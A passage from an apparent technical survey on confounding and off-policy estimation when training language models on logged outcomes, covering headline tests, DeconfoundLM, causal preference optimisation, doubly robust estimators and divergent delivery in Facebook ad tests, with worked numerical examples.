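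Both models then predicted the winners of 8,387 pairs from other tests. Loghmani measured their success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Training on randomised pairs gave an AUC of 0.82, and training on single headlines gave 0.74. The single headlines were therefore clearly useful, even though no two were for the same article.

The difference of 0.08 doesn't measure the harm from confounding alone. The first model learned from 27,745 headlines and the second from 7,285. The first also predicted which of two headlines won, while the second predicted a click rate. A fairer comparison would train both models on the same number of headlines.

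Real logs could also be more confounded than this simulated one. Loghmani chose each headline at random from those in its test, whereas a company publishes the headline its editors like best. If editors write their most dramatic headlines for stories they expect to be popular, a model trained on the log will attribute the stories' popularity to the drama.

### Why ordinary validation favours the confounder

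Loghmani got the best results from the model trained on single headlines by using stronger L2 regularisation than the standard method would select. L2 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the model's squared weights to the training loss, so a larger λ keeps the weights small and makes it harder for the model to fit patterns in the data. Developers usually choose the λ that gives the smallest error on validation data, which they have kept out of training. Here that value was 18,000, but the best AUC on real headline tests came at 50,000.

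The validation data had the same confounding as the training data. Average click rates varied from month to month, and the two sets' monthly averages had a correlation of at least 96%. Learning which months and topics did well therefore reduced the validation error, but it can't help choose between two headlines for the same article in the same month.

Suppose click rates are half a percentage point above average in good months and half a point below in bad ones, while a good headline adds 0.2 points and a bad one subtracts 0.2. Months then contribute a variance of 0.25 and headlines a variance of 0.04. A model that uses only the month would score better in validation on the log than one that uses only headline quality, because it explains 86% of the variation in click rates rather than 14%. But the headline model would predict the winner of every headline test, while the month model would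 do no better than chance.

Loghmani's results fit this explanation. As λ increased beyond a moderate level, the model's predictions followed the monthly pattern less closely, and performance on the headline tests peaked at a λ well past that decline. Larger models needed a larger λ. But regularisation is a crude remedy for confounding, because it shrinks every weight, including those that capture the effect of the words. A company with only a log also wouldn't know to choose a λ of 50,000. A few hundred randomised tests would help, because the company could use them to choose λ even if they were too few to train on.

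### Subtracting the confounder

Loghmani also proposes a method that removes a known confounder directly, called DeconfoundLM. Suppose a company wants a model to write titles for holiday rentals, and its log shows that listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings. They may get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on the log could learn to call everything affordable, including a luxury villa. DeconfoundLM assumes that

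outcome = text effect + confounder effect + noise.

The company first estimates the confounder's effect, here the effect of price on bookings. It subtracts this from each outcome and trains the reward model on what is left. Other methods, such as ODIN, train the reward model not to depend on the confounder at all. Loghmani argues that this doesn't suit business data, because price does affect bookings.

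Loghmani tested the method on sports headlines with artificial scores. Each headline's score was its sentiment (how positive it sounded) plus 0.1 times a popularity value, plus noise. Popularity was 1 for teams on the US West Coast, 2 for teams in the centre and 3 for teams on the East Coast, plus some noise. An ideal method would learn to write positive headlines without mentioning East Coast teams more often.

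In a second, entangled simulation, popularity also fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, as it might if sad events drew larger audiences. Each extra unit of sentiment then goes with a change in score of 1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05, so positive headlines appear slightly worse even though sentiment itself still adds one point to the score. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines and how many mentioned East Coast teams.

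| Training signal | Sentiment, first simulation | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast mentions, first simulation | East Coast mentions, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 | 466 | 466 |
| Observed score | 0.73 | 0.49 | 1,190 | 1,119 |
| Observed score, with popularity in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.49 | 544 | 845 |
| Observed score, with popularity in the final layer | 0.82 | 0.52 | 499 | 808 |
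| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 531 | 490 |

A model that only imitated existing headlines had an average sentiment of 0.48. So in the entangled case, training on the observed score taught the model almost nothing about sentiment, and the model mentioned East Coast teams far too often. DeconfoundLM came close to the model trained on true sentiment in both simulations. According to a later version of the paper, DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN and the other methods in the entangled case.

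Giving the model the popularity value as an input worked fairly well in the first simulation but failed in the second. A likely reason is that popularity and sentiment were closely linked. A reward model can predict the score almost exactly from the popularity value and the team mentioned in the headline, so learning to recognise sentiment improves its predictions very little.

Ordinary regression has a similar problem. In the entangled case, popular headlines also tend to be negative, so the two effects on the score nearly cancel. A regression of score on popularity alone would find almost no popularity effect to subtract. An instrument avoids this problem. Loghmani doesn't name the one used in the simulations, but the team's region could serve as an example. Moving from a West Coast to an East Coast team raises popularity by 2 and the score by 0.2, so each unit of popularity adds 0.1 to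 the score. This holds if headlines about the two regions are equally positive on average and if region affects the score only through popularity.

These conditions are easy to meet in a simulation. A rental company would need something that changes prices but has no other connection with bookings, and a local tax might qualify. The company must also know the confounders and have a record of them. DeconfoundLM can't subtract the effect of a celebrity mentioning a listing if nobody recorded the mention.

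The additive formula is also limited because it assumes that a busy day affects every headline equally. If a good headline gains 0.2 percentage points on a quiet day and 0.6 on a busy one, subtracting the average effect of busy days still gives good headlines from those days too much credit. On Stack Exchange, the logarithm in Askell and colleagues' scoring rule would help with this problem, because upvotes are roughly views multiplied by the share of viewers who vote, and a logarithm turns this product into a sum. If a record of views existed, one could then subtract the effect of exposure, though rounding and small vote counts would make the result less exact.

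### When the text changes the thing being adjusted for

The entangled simulation depends on an assumption about why negative headlines and popularity go together, because two different explanations would produce identical data. If sad events draw large audiences and also lead editors to write sad headlines, popularity is a confounder and DeconfoundLM correctly removes its effect. But if the sad wording itself attracts readers, making a headline more positive would lose those readers, with a total effect on the score of −0.05. Removing the effect of popularity would then train the model to write headlines that do slightly worse.

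Whether to adjust forum votes for views depends on why the views differ. Suppose answer A gets 20 upvotes from 1,000 views and answer B gets 10 from 500. Both have a rate of 2%, so adjusting for views produces a tie. This is correct if A had more views because its author posted it on a Monday. But if other sites linked to A because it was so clear, the extra views are part of the benefit of its clarity, and the adjustment removes that benefit.

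Adjusting for a consequence of the text can even create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half of all answers are well written and, independently, half have famous authors. A famous author adds 10 votes to an answer, and good writing adds none. An answer reaches the site's front page if it is well written or has a famous author. Among all answers, the well-written and badly written ones both average 5 extra votes. On the front page, the well-written answers still average 5, because half of them have famous authors, but the badly written ones average 10, because all of them do. An analyst who compares only front-page answers would wrongly conclude that good writing reduces an answer's votes by 5.

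Statisticians call a variable like the front page a collider, because two causes affect it. It is safest to adjust for variables that were settled before anyone read the text, such as the posting time, the question and the author's reputation at the time. Views, position on the page and later votes are usually not settled by then.

Even dates can be hard to classify as confounders. Loghmani points out that changes in Upworthy's editorial staff may have caused some of the monthly changes in its click rates. If new editors wrote better headlines, subtracting each month's average would remove a real effect of the writing.

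### Averaging over the settings in which people judged

Le, Nguyen and colleagues adjust for confounders without an instrument or an additive formula in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2026). They assume that people judge texts in different settings, which affect both the prompts and the judgements. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmless one. In the Stanford dataset, the setting is the subreddit (Reddit community) where the discussion took place.

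The method aims to find how often A would beat B if the setting had no influence on which texts people judged. For a prompt x and settings u, this is

sum over u of P(A beats B, given x and u) × P(u).

This formula, called backdoor adjustment, weights each setting by how common it is overall, while a raw log weights it by how common it is for this prompt.

Suppose a prompt asks how to open a locked door. Reply A gives detailed instructions, and reply B is cautious. In the helpful setting 90% of raters prefer A, and in the harmless setting 20% do. If 80% of the judgements come from the harmless setting, A wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% of the time, and the raw label favours B. With equal weights, which Le and colleagues use when there are few settings, A wins 55% of the time and the label favours A. Whether equal weighting is an improvement depends on which instruction the developer wants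 the model to follow.

On the Stanford dataset, the method raised accuracy on held-out labels from 58.6% to 64.5% for two models and from 60.5% to 63.7% for a third. On Anthropic's dataset, the gains were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. At that size, an accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of about 3 points. When another language model judged the fine-tuned models' replies, the method beat ordinary direct preference optimisation in five of six comparisons, by at most 2.2 points.

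These tests can't show that the method removed confounding. The held-out labels come from the same settings as the training labels, so they have the same bias, just as Loghmani's validation data did. A method that removed the bias might well predict the held-out labels less accurately.

The training procedure also departs from the formula. It inserts randomly sampled settings into each pair's prompt but keeps the label from the pair's real setting. A label from an anthropology forum can therefore train the model as if people on a cooking forum had made the same choice. The formula requires the choice that people on the cooking forum would have made, which the data don't contain. Le and colleagues' method may still help by making the model less sensitive to irrelevant text in the prompt, but this would not be a causal correction.

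### When the confounder is the person judging

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse a confounder that, unlike time or traffic, changes what people like. In their example, medical experts write their own prompts, and the experts' taste for jargon affects the comparison because it helps one reply and not the other. Generosity towards every reply would cancel out when the same rater compares two replies.

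Recording who made each judgement helps only if there is overlap, meaning that different kinds of people judge the same kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. When each objective appeared with only one kind of prompt in training, every model they tried scored below 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, on examples that paired an objective with the other kind of prompt.

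The methods rely on different assumptions:

| Approach | What must be on record | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only pairs that the later comment won | Posting times | A later comment never gets more exposure than an earlier one |
| DeconfoundLM | The confounder and a valid instrument | The confounder's effect adds to the text's effect |
| Le and colleagues | Every confounder | Each kind of text appears in every setting |
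| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Who judged, or what they wanted | Each kind of person judges every kind of prompt |

A company can sometimes make the last assumption true by changing how it collects data. It could randomly assign who judges each prompt, so that experts judge some prompts written by other users, and other users judge some written by experts. A forum can't do this for votes it has already collected, but it could show some new readers old answers in random order, with the vote counts and authors' names hidden. Their votes would show whether the corrected labels are more accurate than the raw ones.

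## Logged outcomes reweighted for a new model: causal preference optimisation

On a forum or a shopping site, each text usually has an outcome, such as a vote count or a star rating. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) train language models on these outcomes without turning them into pairs. When they wrote the paper, Hugging Face hosted thousands of datasets with a numerical response for each text, but fewer than 50 with paired replies.

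Pairs are also awkward for some tasks. Using pairs to teach a model to avoid hate speech requires someone to write an acceptable alternative to each hateful comment, and the model then learns to favour those alternatives. With single outcomes, training can make a comment less probable using only a reader's judgement that it is hateful.

Single outcomes can be confounded, though. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful comments and also more likely to rate them highly. Lin and colleagues therefore try to find the model whose texts would cause the best responses if readers didn't choose what to read.

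### Estimating outcomes for a model nobody has used

Write g(x) for the average response if everyone in the population read text x, and π(x) for the probability that the new model writes x. The target is the average outcome if random readers received random texts from the new model:

V = sum over texts x of π(x) × g(x).

Readers have responded only to the texts in the log, so this is a problem of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new system would perform from data logged by an older one. Write μ(x) for the probability that a reader in the logged experiment received x. Multiplying and dividing by μ(x) gives

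V = sum over texts x of μ(x) × [π(x)/μ(x)] × g(x).

The sum is now an average over texts drawn the way the experiment drew them, with each outcome multiplied by an importance weight, w(x) = π(x)/μ(x). If the experiment assigned texts to readers at random, the recorded responses Y can replace g(x). For n logged texts, the estimate is

V ≈ (1/n) × sum over logged texts of w(x) × Y.

Like the weights for click position in search results, these weights require overlap, which means μ(x) can't be zero for any text x that the new model might write.

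Suppose a charity's software sent 1,000 donors one of three emails at random, and a new model would send the same emails in different proportions:

| Email | Old share | New share | Weight | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| C | 20% | 60% | 3 | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The old software's donation rate was 19%. The weighted number of donations is 50 × 0.2 + 60 × 1 + 80 × 3 = 310, so the new model's rate should be 31%. The charity can estimate this without comparing two emails or running the new model.

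Causal preference optimisation (CPO), the method of Lin and colleagues, trains the language model to raise this estimate. For every logged text, it needs both π(x), which is computed from the model being trained, and μ(x), which should come from the design of the experiment. If each reader gets a text picked uniformly at random from a collection of n, μ(x) is 1/n.

But μ(x) is then zero for every text outside the collection, and a language model could write any of those texts. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues instead estimated μ(x) with a language model fine-tuned on the collection, which gives other texts some probability too. They point out that estimated probabilities can work better than theoretical ones, because the actual shares in a sample differ by chance from the planned ones. However, their proof that CPO is unbiased assumes that μ(x) is known exactly, so it doesn't fully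 cover their experiments.

The estimate also depends on where zero falls on the outcome scale. If readers rate texts from 0 to 100, nearly every logged text has a positive outcome, so training can raise the estimate by making all of them more probable, even those rated 5. With 50 subtracted from every rating, training would instead make texts rated below 50 less probable. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Adding a constant to every outcome then no longer changes which model scores best.

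### Adding a model that predicts outcomes

A second way to estimate V is to train an outcome model, ĝ(x), to predict readers' responses, and then average its predictions over texts from the new model. This method needs no weights, but any systematic error in the predictions carries over into the estimate.

A doubly robust estimator uses both methods. Adding and subtracting ĝ(x) inside the weighted average splits it into two parts:

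V = average of ĝ(x) over the new model's texts + average of w(x) × [Y − ĝ(x)] over logged texts.

The first part is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the logged responses. Suppose the charity's outcome model predicts donation rates of 15%, 20% and 30% for the three emails. The prediction for the new model is 0.1 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 25.5%. The actual rates differ from the predictions by −5, 0 and +10 points, so the correction is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 5.5 points, and the total is again 31%.

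Now suppose the charity also has the old shares wrong and believes they were 45%, 30% and 25%. Weighting alone gives 26.3%, and prediction alone gives 25.5%. The doubly robust estimate is 29.7%, much closer to 31%. Its error is

sum over texts x of π(x) × [μ(x)/μ̂(x) − 1] × [g(x) − ĝ(x)],

where μ̂(x) is the share the charity believes. For email C, the first bracket is −0.2 and the second is 10 points, so their product is −2 points. C makes up 60% of the new model's emails and so contributes −1.2 points to the error. If either bracket is zero for every text, the whole error disappears, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. If both brackets are large, the combined estimate can still be badly wrong.

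The outcome model also reduces random variation, because the weights multiply only the part of each outcome that it failed to predict. Lin and colleagues prove that this helps if the outcome model has some predictive power and the researchers generate many more texts for it to score than the experiment contains. The resulting training method, DR-CPO, draws those texts from a fixed language model and reweights them towards the model in training, because generating new texts at every step would be slow.

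### Experiments on hate speech and Hong Kong

Lin and colleagues tested both methods with Meta's language model Llama 2 7B. In the first dataset, crowdworkers had judged whether comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab were hateful. In the second, people had read short texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support the protesters. The baselines were a model that only imitated the texts and one trained with the outcome model but without the weighted correction.

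GPT-4 then compared texts from each pair of methods on 2,000 prompts per dataset, choosing the less hateful or more convincing one. The table shows how often the first method won. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points.

| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against imitation | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| CPO against outcome model alone | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against imitation | 52.4% | 47.7% |
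| DR-CPO against outcome model alone | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

DR-CPO beat both baselines on hate speech, but on Hong Kong it did slightly worse than imitation and clearly worse than CPO. The Hong Kong outcome model was a simple regression on categories of words, and Lin and colleagues suggest that its predictions added noise.

All the gains are small, partly because the training changed only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. GPT-4, the judge, is also a weak substitute for readers. In a check with 30 people, it agreed with individuals slightly more than they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases (0.22 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nobody measured whether the new texts changed readers' support for the protesters.

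To test the effect of confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every Hong Kong outcome and trained the outcome models on the result. The weighted part of DR-CPO still used the original responses. They compared each method with its unconfounded version on 600 pairs. With the outcome model alone, the unconfounded version won 54.6% of the time, so confounding did harm. With DR-CPO, it won only 45.6% of the time, so the reversed outcomes apparently helped.

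In theory, DR-CPO should withstand a bad outcome model but not benefit from one. Lin and colleagues do not explain the result, which may be due to the scale's zero point. If the outcome model predicts −60 for a text that readers rated 60, the residual is 120, so training strongly raises the probability of nearly every logged text. The model would then imitate the dataset more closely, and imitation had beaten DR-CPO on the Hong Kong dataset.

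The harm to the other method is also surprisingly small. A model trained towards the opposite of the goal should lose far more than 54.6% of comparisons if the training has much effect. The test is therefore only weak evidence for double robustness in practice.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, examine more generally what confounded logs can contribute. In their setting, users choose between several language models. Someone who likes brevity may pick a terse model and rate it highly, so the ratings partly reflect who chose each model. They prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with a replay of every model on stored prompts, is enough to determine each model's value. The experiment shows how users rate a given output, and the replay shows which outputs each model produces. The large log can then reduce random error, but the causal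 claim doesn't depend on it.

The proof for causal preference optimisation assumes that a model's output depends only on the recorded prompt and context. This assumption usually fails in a long conversation, where users react to earlier replies. In tests on summaries and code, no single way of using the log was always best.

### Why the weights fail on long texts

The charity chose between three emails, but a language model can produce more texts than anyone could list. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model makes every token 5% more probable than the old one, a 100-token text has a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. At 200 tokens the weight is about 17,000, so a few such texts can dominate the estimate.

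The effective sample size measures this problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. For the charity's 1,000 emails, it is about 470.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured the effective sample size after reweighting whole chatbot replies. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Replies from Llama 3.3 70B served as the log, and scores from GPT-5 replaced users' outcomes. When they reweighted the log to represent the same model with different instructions, the effective sample size was about 30 replies, or 0.6% of the total. It was 0.7% for a larger Llama model and 0.4% for a deliberately unhelpful one. The weighted estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only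 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Landesberg and Narayan also tested a copy of the original model that differed only in its random seed. Every weight should have been exactly 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual one. The hosting service apparently didn't report the same token probabilities each time, and small errors add up over a long reply. Many companies couldn't calculate the weights at all because, according to Landesberg and Narayan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't let customers get the probability of a given reply from their chat models.

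Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, probably because the log contained too few relevant replies. For the three systems that differed from the original, only 19% to 49% of logged replies resembled what the new system would typically write. Smoothing spreads influence more evenly over the logged replies, but it adds no data on how people would respond to replies missing from the log.

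Overlap can hold in the strict mathematical sense and still be too weak to be useful. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but if the old system would write a certain reply once in a trillion attempts, a log of 5,000 replies will almost certainly contain no data on it. Lin and colleagues argue that overlap is unlikely to be a problem in practice, because developers often fine-tune a model on similar texts first. Fine-tuning does bring the new model closer to the log, but the new model may still write replies that the old system almost never would.

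### What to do when overlap is poor

Suppose the charity had sent email C to only 1% of donors, and the new model would still send it to 60%. Each donation from C would have a weight of 60, so one extra donation from C among 1,000 emails would raise the estimate by 6 percentage points.

Clipping reduces this variation but adds bias, as it did with search clicks. With the weights capped at 10, C contributes on average 4 points to the estimated donation rate instead of 24, and the total falls from 31% to 11%. The estimate then undervalues what the new model does differently. Clipping adds less bias to a doubly robust estimator if the outcome model predicts well, because the cap affects only the correction.

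The charity could instead keep the new model close to the old one, for example with the penalty β used in preference training. If the penalty limits the rise in C's share to 5%, from 1%, C's weight is 5 and the estimate for the new model is fairly reliable. But the charity then sends its best email to only one donor in twenty. The estimate needn't be biased, but the search favours models that resemble the old one.

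Relying on the outcome model avoids weights altogether, and no method did better in Landesberg and Narayan's tests. They generated new replies with each system and scored them with a cheap language model whose scores they had adjusted to match GPT-5's. This ordered 94% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimator ordered 78% correctly with raw weights and 94% with smoothed weights, so using weights did not improve accuracy.

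As with predicted headline clicks, predictions learned from old texts may not hold for new ones. The adjusted scores rated the deliberately unhelpful system 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 real outcomes for each new system and checking whether the average prediction error is close to zero. A company whose outcome is a click or a purchase would need to show some of the new texts to users.

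### Weighting choices instead of whole texts

Overlap improves if the analyst counts similar texts as the same choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a chatbot that first picks a tool and a style for its reply. The weights compare how often the old and new systems pick each tool and style, ignoring the exact words. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. The method also divides by the estimated probability that a user leaves a rating, which corrects for some of the selection bias from users who don't leave one. It evaluates each turn separately, so it can't show whether a style helps over weeks of coaching.

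*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) pools similar sentences. Its weights compare how often the new and old systems would write something close to the logged sentence. A wider definition of "close" makes the weights smaller and steadier, but it also mixes sentences that readers may respond to differently. For example, it might group "Donate today" with "Don't donate today".

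Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, learn a few categories from the logged texts, chosen to predict outcomes and to occur in most contexts. For a new context, their method picks the best category and has the old system write drafts until one falls into it. A category that the old system produces 5% of the time takes 20 drafts on average. Because the old system writes the final text, the average outcome recorded for that category in similar contexts still applies. A different model might write better or worse texts within the same category, and we couldn't tell which from the log.

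On a benchmark of film descriptions with simulated user responses, this raised the average outcome from 0.10 to 0.24. A version of Kiyohara and colleagues' method reached 0.27, but its results varied much more between runs, and it also had access to the prompt that produced each description. Schweisthal and colleagues' method does not search for the best text within a category, which makes its estimate more reliable but gives up some possible gains.

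### Double robustness for pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to preference labels. Their target is the probability that a reply from the new model beats one from a reference model, which wrote both replies in every labelled pair. They estimate it by adding two parts. The first uses a preference model to predict how often the new model's replies would beat the logged ones. The second corrects the prediction with the average of

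½ × [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)],

where Z is 1 if reply y₁ won and 0 if y₂ won, and ĝ is the predicted probability that y₁ wins. Suppose y₁ won although the preference model gave it only a 60% chance, and the weights are 3 and 0.5. The correction is ½ × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the two weights are equal, the label contributes no correction, because the new model favours neither reply more than the reference model did.

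Xu and colleagues prove that errors in the preference model and in the reference probabilities affect their method's result mainly through the product of the two errors. In their analysis, ordinary reinforcement learning is exposed to the full error of its reward model, and direct preference optimisation to the full error of its reference probabilities. Their method also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can handle preferences that form a cycle.

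They checked the first claim on film reviews, where the new model's true win rate was known to be 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with an unsuitable one, or both. The estimation error became small as the sample grew when one of the two was intact, but when both were wrong it stayed much larger and barely fell beyond 800 pairs. This tests double robustness more clearly than the Hong Kong experiment because the true win rate was known.

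When used to train models, two versions of the method beat both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation at summarising Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-4o mini. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with reinforcement learning but was about level with direct preference optimisation. Xu and colleagues clip the weights, but acknowledge that large differences between the new and reference models may still be a problem.

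This kind of double robustness protects against errors in the models, but not against errors in the labels. The proof assumes that Z records a real judgement between the two replies. If Z marks y₁ as the winner because y₁ ran on a busier day, the correction moves the estimate towards that wrong label.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights labelled pairs to keep a reward model accurate as training changes the language model. It weights each pair by how likely the current model is to produce it, compared with the model that originally did, then retrains the reward model on the same labels. If the model writes the two replies independently, a pair's weight is the product of the two replies' weights, so two replies with weights of 10 give a pair with a weight of 100. Overlap can therefore fail sooner for pairs than for single texts.

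### Whether to turn outcomes into pairs

A preference pair records which text did better but not whether either was good. If readers judge two comments equally hateful, the pair yields no label, but training on each comment's own outcome can make the model less likely to produce either. Pairing also excludes texts that have no other text to compare with in the same context, which in many logs is nearly all of them.

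Win-or-loss labels also discard the size of the difference. Landesberg and Narayan used a language model's scores to estimate how often one chatbot reply beats another, either keeping the full scores or reducing each to a win or a loss. The typical error was 0.004 with full scores and 0.061 with wins and losses, even at the best cut-off. However, the win-or-loss method was more reliable when the share of wins differed between the calibration data and the test data.

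*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) gives logged conversations with better outcomes more weight in ordinary fine-tuning, without forming preference pairs. It reports large gains over methods built on imitation and direct preference optimisation, though only language models judged the results.

The advantage of pairs, as in the Upworthy tests, is that the context's effect cancels. Suppose a news site tests a question headline and a statement headline on each of two articles, assigning readers at random but in unequal numbers:

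| Article | Question headline | Statement headline |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 5% of 900 readers | 6% of 100 readers |
| Obscure | 1% of 100 readers | 2% of 900 readers |

The statement wins on both articles, so both pairs give the right label. But a method that ignores the article would learn to write questions, because the overall click rates are 4.6% for questions and 2.4% for statements. Weights can correct this if the log records the article and the probability of showing each headline on it. With the two articles counted equally, the corrected rates are 3% for questions and 4% for statements. The pairs give the right order without those probabilities or an explanation of why one article was more popular.

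A company can often keep both advantages by subtracting each article's average click rate from the click rates of its headlines. With the two headlines weighted equally, the average is 5.5% for the popular article and 1.5% for the obscure one, so each statement scores +0.5 percentage points and each question −0.5. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the article's appeal and preserves the size of the difference between headlines. Like regression on measured effects, this method requires tests that share a comparable metric. If they don't, pairs are safer.

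Both approaches need at least two texts tested in the same context. If a log has only one text per context, the company has to use recorded features, such as topic and time of day, to predict how well any text would have done there.

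## Facebook ads: preference pairs from versions shown to different people

Advertisers on Facebook often write several texts for one ad. Meta, Facebook's owner, has turned about 7 million pairs of these texts into preference labels. Both texts in a pair ran with the same image, title and intended audience. As with headlines for a single article, comparing texts within one ad removes the effect of the product's appeal. But an algorithm chose which person saw which text, so the two groups of viewers may be different kinds of people.

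### How Meta made the pairs

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites ads. An advertiser enters an ad text into Meta's tool, looks at the versions the model suggests and picks up to five texts to run. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a version of Llama 2 trained to imitate rewritten ads. AdLlama is an improved version of that model, trained further based on clicks.

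The labels came from an older feature, Multiple Text Options, in which advertisers wrote every version. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 views on Facebook. They paired texts from ads that differed only in their main text, and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They mention no significance test or minimum difference, so a tiny difference in click rate could produce the same label as a large one.

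They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. They used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which matter more to advertisers but are so rare that purchase rates are much noisier.

During reinforcement learning, the language model's texts tended to become too long, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the score. After too many training steps, the score was still rising but some texts had become repetitive or irrelevant. To decide which stage of training to use, they relied on a small set of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

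### What 57% accuracy means

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs held back from training. Jung and An's headline model scored above 85%, but its test pairs had clearly different click rates.

Many of Meta's labels are probably wrong by chance. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the label is correct only about 64% of the time, according to the label-error formula used earlier for headlines. Even a perfect model would therefore score only about 64% when tested against the labels on such pairs.

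The reward model may be more accurate than its score of 57%. Suppose it identifies the truly better text in a share a of pairs, the labels are right in 64% of pairs, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The model and the labels then agree in 0.64a + 0.36(1 − a) of pairs, which equals 57% when a = 75%. If the labels are right in 80% of pairs, because many texts had far more than 2,000 views, a is only 62%. We can't tell which figure is closer without knowing how large the true differences between texts were.

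This calculation covers only errors due to chance. A model could also score well by learning a bias that the training and test labels share, as with the monthly patterns in Upworthy's click rates.

### Eligible by chance, shown by prediction

Before Facebook shows a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on Meta's predictions of how the user will respond to each ad. Those predictions depend partly on the ad's content.

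Meta still runs its ad auction during a Facebook A/B test. It randomly assigns each user to an arm, where they are eligible to see only one of the two ads. If ad A wins the auction for a user in arm B, Meta withholds it and shows the next-best ad instead. The two groups of eligible users are therefore alike. But within each group, the algorithm shows the ad mainly to people it predicts will respond, and these may be different kinds of people for A and B.

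*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) examines this pattern, known as divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz credit the term to Garrett Johnson, one of the two researchers who noticed the fault in Upworthy's tests. In their example, a landscaping company tests an ad about attractive gardens against one about saving water. The algorithm may show the first to people who like crafts and decorating, and the second to people who like the outdoors. If the water ad gets more clicks, its message may be better, or people who like the outdoors may be more interested in landscaping.

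Click rates don't preserve random assignment because they count only the people who saw each ad. Dividing clicks by the number of people eligible to see each ad would preserve it, but the result would also depend on how often the platform chose to show each ad. For this reason, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, argue that studies based on these tests lack true random assignment of ads to consumers.

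Braun and Schwartz measure the divergence with an odds ratio. Take two types of user, P and Q, and write φ(P, A) for the probability that the platform shows ad A to a type P user who is eligible for it. Then

ρ = [φ(P, A) / φ(Q, A)] / [φ(P, B) / φ(Q, B)].

This equals the odds that a person who saw A is type P, divided by the same odds for B. When ρ = 1, the algorithm may still show the ads disproportionately to one type of user, but it does so equally for both ads. The comparison is then fair among the people the algorithm selects, though they may not resemble the whole intended audience. When ρ differs from 1, the two ads have different audiences.

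### How the better ad can lose

Suppose A gets more clicks than B from both types of user, but the algorithm shows B mostly to the type that clicks more.

| | Click rate, type P | Click rate, type Q | Type P share of viewers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Ad B | 4% | 1% | 80% | 3.4% |

A's overall rate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6%, and B's is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4%. The label favours B, although both types of user are more likely to click on A. The odds ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.8/0.2) = 1/16. This is the same kind of reversal as with the kidney stones, except that an advertiser can't see how the algorithm classifies users and so can't compare the ads within each type.

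To see how much divergence it takes to reverse a label, write a and b for the type P share among viewers of A and B. The overall click rates, in percentage points, are 2 + 3a and 1 + 3b, so A's lead is

1 − 3(b − a).

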